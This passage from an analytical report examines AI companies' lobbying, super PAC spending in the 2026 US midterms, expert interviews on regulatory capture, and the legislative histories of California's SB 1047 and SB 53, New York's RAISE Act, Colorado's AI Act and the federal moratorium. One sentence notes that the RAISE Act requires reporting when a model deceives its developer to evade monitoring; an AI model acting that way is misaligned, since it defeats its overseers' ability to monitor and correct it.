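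## Records and interviews on the AI industry's influence

The companies whose models governments want to test also spend money on lobbying and elections. US law makes them disclose some of this spending, and researchers have used interviews and news reports to study forms of influence that leave no public record. Unlike the studies of patent examiners and Indian auditors, this evidence has no comparison group, so it is better at showing what companies tried to do than what they achieved.

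### Federal lobbying

Organisations that lobby the federal government must report every quarter how much they spent and which subjects they raised.

| Company | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million | $5.9 million |
| Google (Alphabet) | $5.3 million | usually more than $3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million | usually at least $2 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
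| Nvidia | $1.25 million | $2.15 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |

The figures for April to June come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). For the following quarter, Meta's spending comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and the sums that Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI filed come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The entries for Google and Microsoft in the last column are only their usual quarterly levels, from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

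Meta spent slightly more on lobbying in the third quarter than Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI combined. But those three have expanded their lobbying quickly. Four years ago none of them had a federal lobbyist, and Nvidia spent only $640,000 in all of 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, the six companies paid for 324 lobbyists, 111 of them for Alphabet and 86 for Meta.

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts the three newer lobbies' third-quarter spending at about $7.5 million, up 23 percent from the previous quarter and 61 percent from a year earlier. The companies' own filings also show an increase, but they add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, because Nvidia used a definition from tax law and the other two used the one in the lobbying statute. That makes Nvidia's figure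 hard to compare with theirs, but it doesn't explain why the same filings should produce two totals. The watchdog may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms report separately, which would count some money twice, since companies normally include those fees in their own totals.

### What the filings leave out

A company reports one sum for all its federal lobbying, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much of its $5.9 million went to AI. The big technology companies also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes, trade and privacy, among other issues, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

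Companies also needn't disclose which side they took. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that the subject listed on a lobbying form doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed a given clause, and that the amount spent doesn't show that it got anything in return. Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls in the third quarter, but Anthropic has publicly favoured tight limits on selling advanced chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, has opposed them. Adding their spending together as "AI lobbying" would therefore combine spending by opponents on this issue.

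Chief executives seldom appear in the filings, because the law counts people as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client. Yet they may be a company's most effective advocates. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Nvidia's Jensen Huang lobbied for months and built a close relationship with President Trump before the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also sit on a White House advisory council on AI, according to Issue One. Lobbying totals exclude this access and most of what companies spend on research grants, think tanks and advertising.

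### Two election networks and Meta's committees

Super PACs have to name their donors, so more is known about the source of this money. Leading the Future, a super PAC network, started in August 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), it had received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, and $100 million tied to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. The network wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. It has a Republican arm, American Mission, and a Democratic one, Think Big.

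Public First, a rival that favours stricter rules, began a few months later. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU (2026)). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge (2026)) reports that Anthropic has given the nonprofit money on condition that none of it go towards elections. The condition limits what Anthropic paid for directly, but a gift that covers a group's other costs can free other donors' money for campaigning. The Los Angeles Times reports that Public First's side has also received millions from undisclosed donors.

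OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that these groups are independent of them. Anthropic gave money as a company and Brockman gave his own, but both networks depend heavily on people who will gain or lose from AI regulation.

Meta concentrated on the states. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) describes two committees that Meta set up that autumn, one of which pledged tens of millions of dollars for state candidates friendly to AI. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, counted more than $20 million from the AI industry in state races by August 2026, most of it from Meta and Google (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). A few million dollars can dominate a state legislative campaign, and the states pass most American AI laws.

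Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterms. That is a large sum for a new lobby, but Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the election. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spent $166 million.

### Advertisements that leave out AI

Voters who saw these groups' advertisements would seldom have guessed who paid for them. Bellingcat, an investigative news organisation, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) describes how Leading the Future's network praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", and Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-linked committees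 had spent more than $2.8 million on at least seven congressional candidates in Texas. The money went through groups with generic names, and the advertisements did not mention AI.

Public First's side used the same methods. Two of its committees are called Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC. An advertisement supporting Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First backed, quoted President Trump's praise of her.

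Both networks presumably chose these messages because voters care more about other subjects or dislike the AI industry. The result of an election won this way is weak evidence of what voters want done about AI. But the candidate knows who helped her, so the money may affect how she behaves in office even if no voter connected her with AI.

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. In November 2025, while he was running for Congress in a Manhattan district, Leading the Future named him as its first target. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026.

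More money went into supporting Bores than into opposing him, though many accounts treat his defeat as a victory for the industry's money. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Sledge, using federal records, counts $21.3 million for both sides. If money decided the race, Bores should have won, unless attacks work much better than praise. He may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI, and we can't observe the same primary without the advertisements.

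The contest also hurt the side that beat him. Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would give no more.

The effect on other politicians could matter more than the result. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that sponsoring it might attract an $8 million campaign against her and $15 million in support. If some legislators decide not to introduce bills, no record of spending or votes will show it. Researchers could check whether ambitious legislators in particular sponsored fewer AI bills after June 2026, though changes in public opinion would make the comparison difficult.

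### The November results

Leading the Future, which represents the industry's light-touch wing, backed 48 congressional candidates in November's election. Of these, 41 (85 percent) won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First backed 17 candidates, and 10 (59 percent) won. Brad Carson, Public First's co-founder, nonetheless called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts."

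Win rates mostly reflect which candidates a group picks. A network that backs 40 candidates with a 95 percent chance of winning and eight with an even chance should expect 42 winners, even if its advertisements change nothing. Leading the Future spread its money widely and supported many candidates in safe seats. It spent at least $54 million, or roughly $1.1 million per candidate, while Public First spent $63 million, or about $3.7 million per candidate. Public First's lower success rate may only mean that it backed candidates in harder races.

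Most of the direct spending came before the general election. Sledge found that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. This was a sensible use of money, because the primary decides who goes to Congress in a safe district, but it also means that most of the November victories were never in doubt. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. That fits Leading the Future's 41 winners only if Stan was counting a much narrower group of races.

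The result also depends on whether one counts seats or dollars. White, in *Election results*, examined 88 seats where AI or cryptocurrency groups spent money during the primaries. The groups got the outcome they wanted in 80 (91 percent), but only 72 percent of the money was spent on the winning side, because the groups spent more on some of the races they lost.

The groups' largest general-election spending failed to overcome a national swing to the Democrats. Leading the Future's Republican arm and an allied committee spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). She lost, although Trump had carried the state by 18 points two years earlier (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Democrats won both chambers of Congress that night. *How AI Backlash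 Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of their success to anger over data centres, so the industry's reputation may have hurt its candidates more than its money helped them.

Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee that candidate's vote either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. Companies may still gain access to these politicians, as donors did in Kalla and Broockman's experiment. A better test of influence would compare the votes on AI bills of members the networks supported with those of similar members they didn't support. This isn't possible yet because the new Congress does not meet until January 2027.

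### Interviews with policy experts

Most of what companies do to influence policy happens out of sight, but researchers can learn about it by asking people who work close to it. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy in early 2024 about what capture would look like, which companies were influencing policy and how.

In 15 of the 17 interviews, the experts named agenda-setting, by which they meant that companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others. Advocacy, which includes ordinary lobbying, came up in 13 interviews, and academic capture, or influence over researchers through money and jobs, came up in 10. Information management, such as choosing what to tell officials, came up in nine. The media and officials' respect for successful technology companies each came up in seven.

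These numbers count the experts who thought of each channel. They don't measure how often companies use it or whether it works. With so few interviews, the difference between 15 and 13 is too small to be meaningful. None of the experts worked for an AI developer at the time, so the study has no current insider's account of what a company intended. Insiders might have known more but would have had reasons to hide it, so interviewing a few would not have settled the question of intent.

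Most of the experts in the study did not think that AI companies had captured US policy yet, though commentators sometimes cite it as evidence that they have. The experts worried more about weak regulation, or none, than about strict rules that shut out competitors. Exempting small developers from licensing costs would do little to prevent weak or absent regulation.

The interviews also took place before either election network existed and before Trump returned to office, when Congress had recently been discussing licences for AI developers. By autumn 2026, the White House was negotiating directly with the companies. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed to internal controls, board oversight and outside audits, in a pact that Trump called "morally binding". If legislators decide that such promises make a statute unnecessary, the companies will have influenced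 the agenda without opposing any bill. But legislators could also base a law on the pact.

### Funding researchers and hiring officials

Documented cases of AI companies funding research are easy to find. Facebook, now Meta, gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million in 2019 for an institute on the ethics of AI. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several foundations to set up a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research. Such grants may pay for work that embarrasses the companies, and safety researchers often need a company's cooperation to study its models. The funding is more likely to skew which questions researchers study than to make their results unsound. A company can fund sound research on how to make its models safer while nobody funds research on whether it should release them.

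People move between government and the AI industry in both directions. OpenAI hired a former Trump adviser to lead its global energy policy, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, whose government created Britain's AI Safety Institute, became an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic the same year. Michael Kratsios went from Scale AI to leading the White House science office.

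None of these moves shows that anyone did a company a favour. The study of patent examiners could detect favouritism because it covered more than a million comparable decisions, each linked to a named examiner. Officials who work on AI policy make a few large decisions together, and each decision is different. For better evidence, researchers will need agencies to record who made each decision.

### Counting influence in the news

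Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2026) sought broader evidence than a small set of interviews could provide. They listed 27 mechanisms by which companies might capture AI policy, searched 100 news articles for them and found 249 instances.

Newspapers cover influence unevenly. An episode can enter a sample of news articles only if a journalist heard about it and an editor thought it worth printing, which favours famous companies, public quarrels and dramatic failures. The business victories Culpepper studied, on dull rules that few voters cared about, would rarely appear, while one well-covered episode can turn up in several articles. The list of mechanisms is therefore more useful than how often each one appears, because a single good example is enough to show that a mechanism exists.

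The coders also found it hard to agree. At first they agreed completely on only 21 of the 100 articles, though complete agreement is a strict test when there are 27 mechanisms to look for. Two coders who judged each mechanism separately and differed on one judgement in 18 would also agree completely on only about 21 articles. They would still disagree about 150 times in all, which is a lot compared with 249 instances. The real number depends on how the disagreements clustered. Coders can settle such differences through discussion, but that doesn't show that another team would have settled them the same way.

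Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure how much capture occurs. Their instances are reports of attempts to influence policy and the channels used, and few news stories could establish what the public interest required or what the policy would have been without a company's influence. An article reporting that a company met ministers and that a rule then became weaker would provide only part of the evidence that Carpenter and Moss require to show capture.

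Spending records, interviews and news reports all suggest that AI companies work hard to shape policy, through many channels besides lobbying. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the sources overlap. Experts read the news, journalists interview experts, and both read the spending reports, so a mistaken story could appear in all three. The records are the most reliable source, since companies can face penalties for false filings, but they cover little besides lobbying and election spending. There is hardly any independent measurement of agenda-setting, which the experts mentioned most.

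### A divided industry

Some companies favour more oversight of AI, according to an article from the Project On Government Oversight, and its figures show that Public First spent more on the midterms than the known minimum for Leading the Future. Yet Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, told the organisation that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". AI developers are also not the only ones lobbying. The Recording Industry Association of America, whose members worry about AI companies' use of their music, paid lobbyists over $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government.

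In Stigler's model the industry is a single buyer of regulation, so the model works poorly when one part of an industry pays for strict rules and another part pays for weak ones. The two sides' interests differ for business reasons as well as on principle. Nvidia sells chips to anyone allowed to buy them, venture capitalists own shares in young companies that dislike fixed costs, and Anthropic has built its reputation on safety. Opposing campaigns can also hide the effect of money. If one network's spending raises support for a bill by five points and the other's lowers it by five, a researcher will see no change and may conclude that neither had any influence.

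The split does not extend to every issue. NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI. OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection when competitors share information, which would also benefit other developers. Where all the companies want the same thing, the older theories apply, and there may be no rich opponent to draw attention to their requests. Campaigners who rely on one company's money to fight another may also find it harder to raise issues on which the two companies agree.

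Because AI companies disagree about regulation, people can easily accuse only the companies they dislike of capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by frightening people. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* points out that federal policy came to match what the biggest lobbying spenders wanted, since Trump ordered action against state AI laws that Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had opposed. A match between policy and a company's wishes doesn't prove capture, because by that standard Anthropic's support for the California and New York laws would prove that it had captured those states.

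Each accusation needs the same evidence. Against Anthropic, a critic would have to show that a rule it sought burdens its rivals more than itself, leaves the public worse off, and was adopted partly because of Anthropic's efforts. Against Leading the Future's donors, they would have to show that overriding state laws removed protections worth more than the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules, and that the donors' money contributed to the decision. The evidence of influence is strongest for Nvidia's chip sales, because the decision followed months of personal lobbying. But Trump may have wanted the sales for his own reasons, and people disagree about whether they serve the public.

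Neither network can easily get what it wants from Congress. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The federal law that Leading the Future wants, which would override state laws, would also need 60 votes. With 56 Democratic senators from January, each side has a good chance of blocking the other, which would leave the state laws in force.

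## Case histories of AI legislation in the United States and the European Union

A case history follows a bill from its first draft to its last. If the drafts, letters and votes are dated, it can show who asked for a change and when a clause was removed. Case histories are a poor guide to how often this happens, because writers choose bills that became famous. Comparing the first draft with the final law can also exaggerate the opponents' influence, because drafters who expect to bargain may ask for more than they want, as the agency does in Groll and O'Halloran's model.

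### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the June version applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2028 they would also need a certificate from an outside auditor. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would accredit the auditors and, from 2027, could change the computing threshold.

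Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill and several trade associations opposed it. The state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1.

In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it would support the bill only with substantial changes. It argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so the state should let companies write their own safety protocols and punish them mainly if they lied about those protocols or after a catastrophe. It asked legislators to abolish the Frontier Model Division, drop a rule on uniform pricing, remove the threat of perjury charges, and extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days.

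Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, the pricing rule and the perjury clause. The state could now seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Anthropic did not get everything it wanted, because the bill kept the 72-hour deadline and a requirement that cloud providers check the identity of customers who buy enough computing power to train a large model.

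The dates and the overlap suggest that the letter influenced the bill. But other companies, academics and open-source developers had also asked for changes, and Calvin, who worked for one of the sponsors, credits all of them. Nobody has published a record of why Wiener accepted each change.

The Assembly passed the amended bill by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Elon Musk supported it, while Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, criticised it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly, so Newsom was pivotal even though only 15 Assembly members had voted against the bill.

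Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, points to an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry as another possible reason for the veto.

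A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how people use them. It puts its main duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue. His objection to the scope of SB 1047 therefore can't fully explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. The burden on developers probably mattered more, because SB 53 requires much less of them. This is consistent with the lobbying having worked, but also with Newsom having thought a rough threshold was acceptable for a disclosure rule but not for a stricter one.

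### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers to recommend a policy. Wiener introduced SB 53 early in 2025 and revised it to follow the group's final report, published in June (Lima-Strong 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). The governor had in effect helped to choose the starting point for a bill that would later need his signature.

The text first became stronger. In the middle of 2025, an Assembly committee added a duty to disclose when a model exceeded the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Then, in early September, Wiener cut it back. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the cuts and gave the reason for them, which was "to address opposition concerns". The main ones were:

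- The bill no longer required independent audits from 2030.
- The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers.
- Some kinds of safety incident now counted only if they resulted in harm.
- The attorney general lost the power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, a state department will advise the legislature each year on whether to change the definitions.

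The last of these got little attention, but it may matter most in the long run. An official could have changed the definition by regulation, but now both chambers and the governor must agree to change it, and research on punctuated equilibrium suggests that they will seldom revisit it.

Official documents rarely state that legislators weakened a bill for its opponents. This one does, but it doesn't show which opponent asked for which cut. San Francisco Public Press (2026) requested Wiener's correspondence with the industry, but he did not respond, and legislative officials withheld the records under an exemption for lawmakers' letters.

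California's legislature passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Anthropic supported the bill. Meta called the new law a positive step and OpenAI said it was pleased, though neither had championed the bill. Trade associations that represent some of the same companies had urged Governor Newsom to veto it, but he signed it.

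SB 53 closely resembles the law that Anthropic proposed in July 2024. Large developers must publish a safety framework, but the state doesn't prescribe its contents. They can be penalized for failing to publish one, misleading the public or violating their own framework. They have 15 days to report an incident, the period that Anthropic had asked for. But Anthropic had also proposed that courts consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when deciding whether it was liable for a catastrophe, in exchange for weaker enforcement before any harm occurred. SB 53 has no such clause, so it is weaker on liability than what a leading developer had said it would accept.

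### New York's RAISE Act

Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes designed the RAISE Act to require developers to write a safety plan, have outsiders review it, and disclose serious incidents, and to stop them from firing employees who raised concerns. Legislators removed the outside review and the whistleblower protections before they passed the bill in June 2025. Bores's office said existing labour law already covered most of the whistleblower section. The version that passed still barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

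Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reports that industry groups turned to Governor Kathy Hochul after lobbying unsuccessfully against the bill in the legislature. They had time to lobby her because the governor can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill. She can also offer to sign it if legislators promise to pass changes, called chapter amendments, in a second bill.

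In December Hochul proposed replacing the bill's whole text with SB 53, almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Her position resembled that of the agenda setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model. If the legislators refused, she could veto the bill, so they had reason to accept any text they preferred to no law.

But the lawmakers did better than the model predicts. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that they restored the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which runs from when a company reasonably believes one has occurred. They also won a new state office to oversee AI developers. The simplest explanation is that a veto would have hurt Hochul too, since she wanted to sign an AI law.

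New York's governor signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. Her first signature shifted the bargaining advantage to the legislature, because the stronger original would have taken effect if legislators had not passed the amendments in time. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) notes that no law obliges legislators to keep a promise to pass amendments, but that none had ever broken one. Legislators keep these promises because they will need the same governor to sign their other bills.

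All four texts in the table use a threshold of 10^26 operations, although the version of RAISE that legislators first passed also covered some smaller models trained to imitate larger ones.

| Provision | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, as signed | RAISE, as passed | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Training cost over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million | Training cost over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million |
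| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of development cost, excluding labour | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

The switch from cost to revenue affects new companies most. A start-up could raise billions of dollars, train one of the world's most powerful models and earn almost nothing from it in the first year. Under the amended act, it would have to publish basic facts about the model and report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework.

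The narrower definition of an incident affects every developer. The original act required developers to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy. The amended act requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury, by which time a warning is of little use.

The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a report if a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no one is hurt. San Francisco Public Press therefore goes slightly too far when it concludes that companies will now have to report only after deaths, injuries or enormous financial losses.

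The newspaper also calls the two states' laws nearly indistinguishable in effect. They share most of their wording, but New York charges large developers for the cost of oversight and forbids them to operate there without a current disclosure statement. It also lets its regulator adopt further reporting rules, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. If the regulator uses that power, the two states' requirements could diverge further without another legislative vote.

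Hochul justified the rewrite by saying that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). There are at least three other possible explanations. An anonymous source in Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* guessed that Leading the Future had scared her by attacking Bores. She may have wanted donations, since a major backer of that network helped her raise money in San Francisco. Or she may have wanted one standard for both states while President Trump was threatening to override state laws.

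None of these explanations is easy to confirm. The bill's supporters also raised money for Hochul, at an event co-hosted by Bores that brought in about $250,000. Lapowsky's sources said that her first proposal went further than New York's own technology lobby had asked, and that the group preferred some of the wording in RAISE. That counts against the idea that she simply adopted the local lobby's requests, though national companies may have wanted more. She demands changes to about one in seven bills, so doing so here was not unusual, although replacing a bill's entire text must be much rarer.

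### Colorado's AI Act

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law for private companies. It would require developers and users of systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with public reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They later changed it.

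Legislators tried to rewrite the law in the spring of 2025 and failed. At a special session that August, they postponed it to the end of June 2026. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that a task force was then preparing changes with advice from businesses and consumer groups. In May 2026, weeks before the new deadline, the legislature repealed the act and replaced it with a much narrower one, so the original duties never applied.

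President Trump's executive order on state AI laws can't have started Colorado's retreat from its AI act. The order singled out the act for criticism in December 2025, but legislators had already delayed it four months earlier. The retreat goes back to the doubts Governor Polis had on the day he signed the act and to companies' complaints about the cost of complying. The order may have contributed to the final rewrite. Since Polis shared many of the companies' complaints, it is hard to know how far the companies changed his mind.

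The long gap between the act's signing and its effective date also made the retreat easier. A two-year preparation period gives an industry two more legislative sessions in which to lobby. Companies could already estimate what the act would cost them, while no one had yet gained a right under it that they could defend.

### Party divisions over AI

Democrats wrote the laws in California, New York and Colorado, and a Republican president has attacked state laws like them. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff examined whether AI was becoming a partisan issue, using a survey of state legislators and four debates over laws that passed.

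A survey sent to 7,355 legislators in December 2021 received 129 replies. Respondents from both parties mostly favoured action. Overall, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, and 73 percent considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed over methods, with 67 percent of Democrats preferring formal government regulation to softer approaches, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. They also disagreed about some uses of AI. About half of Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, but only 18 percent of Republicans did.

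The survey's evidence of agreement between the parties is weaker than its evidence of disagreement. With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans in the sample, a gap between the parties would have to be roughly 18 percentage points to be reliably distinguishable from chance. Jacobson and colleagues treat several smaller gaps as signs of consensus, but the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. Only 2 percent of legislators replied, and none of the respondents came from California.

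The debates show how a bill gains or loses the other party's votes. A 2019 Idaho bill originally required proof that software for assessing defendants before trial was free of bias. Some Republicans denied there was any racial bias to correct, so the sponsor, also a Republican, dropped that requirement and kept a rule letting the public inspect how the software worked. The bill then passed unanimously.

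In 2019, Illinois legislators agreed that employers must tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. But two years later, some Republicans opposed a requirement that certain employers report the race of the applicants they accepted and rejected.

In 2021, a Colorado bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote, with insurance associations and civil rights groups on opposite sides. The following year, a bill restricting the use of facial recognition by police and schools won some Republican votes, although its rules were stricter than those in the insurance bill. Six academics supported it, and only two industry witnesses opposed it.

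Jacobson and colleagues call the choice of setting "subsystem shopping". An advocate can present the same technology as a matter of policing, education or privacy, and each framing brings different allies and opponents. Companies can do the same. Idaho's bail industry helped write the state's law because it would have lost business if the software led to more defendants being released before trial.

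Jacobson and colleagues also warn that early agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which one party sees a weak rule as a first step and the other hopes no further rules will follow. They studied only laws that passed, so they could not observe bills that party conflict had blocked.

More recent evidence suggests that whether the parties divide over AI laws depends on the subject. Brennen finds that 31 percent of the AI laws enacted in the first half of 2026 had sponsors from both parties, almost the same share as in 2025. By July, 61 percent of the states where Republicans control the governorship and both chambers had passed an AI law, as had 69 percent of those where Democrats do. Both parties have regulated companion chatbots, though Republicans want stronger age checks. But only Democratic states have passed safety laws for frontier models. That makes such a law harder to pass in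 Congress, where it would need Republican votes.

### The moratorium

Opponents of state AI laws tried to block most of them at once through Congress. In May 2025 the US House voted 215 to 214 to pass a large tax and spending bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. House leaders had brought the bill to the floor under a closed rule, which allowed no floor amendments, so a Republican who disliked the moratorium could vote against it only by voting against the whole bill, including the president's tax cuts. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the clause was there.

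The sponsors had followed the strategy in Ali and colleagues' model by tying the AI moratorium to unrelated spending and to a deadline. Because the moratorium was in a budget bill, it also needed only a simple majority in the Senate. But senators can offer unlimited amendments to such a bill, so they could vote on the moratorium by itself.

Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect children and Tennessee's musicians, so the two agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and add exceptions. State officials from both parties and child-safety groups still objected, and Blackburn abandoned the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

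The margin exaggerates how unpopular the idea was. Once the deal had collapsed, the clause was certain to be removed, and senators gained nothing by defending it. Cruz himself voted to remove it. The vote was still a clear defeat for the companies and investors who had wanted the moratorium. It also supports the theories of agenda control, since the same clause survived in the chamber where leaders could prevent a separate vote and failed in the chamber where they couldn't.

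### The executive order and the preemption bills

President Trump then tried to restrain state AI regulation without Congress. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so his order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to consider withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

Data that Brennen compared in July 2026 show no clear effect of the threat to states' broadband funding on whether they passed AI laws. If the threat had worked, states with more to lose should have passed fewer laws. States that had passed AI laws that year were due an average of $742 million, and those that hadn't were due $921 million. But the second group included California, which has a very large allocation and had not yet finished its session. Moving California into the first group reverses the comparison, to $874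 million against $780 million.

A permanent override of state AI laws requires a statute. By March 2026, the White House was urging Congress to pass one (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). One proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, was under discussion by June. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed some of the preemption proposals and found that they focus on how companies develop AI and leave states free to set rules for the systems they buy. In November, Gaikwad and colleagues reported that Congress had still not passed a preemption law.

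Krehbiel's model would predict this, because such a bill, unlike the 2025 moratorium, would have to overcome a filibuster. Democrats who might accept a national standard would want strong federal rules in return, but many supporters of preemption favor it because they want fewer rules.

### The halt to Fable and Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 the federal government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model. According to Brennen, the administration restricted or delayed the release of advanced models on national-security grounds while opposing state safety laws for such models. The halt did not last, and in November Anthropic made a later version, Fable 5.2, generally available.

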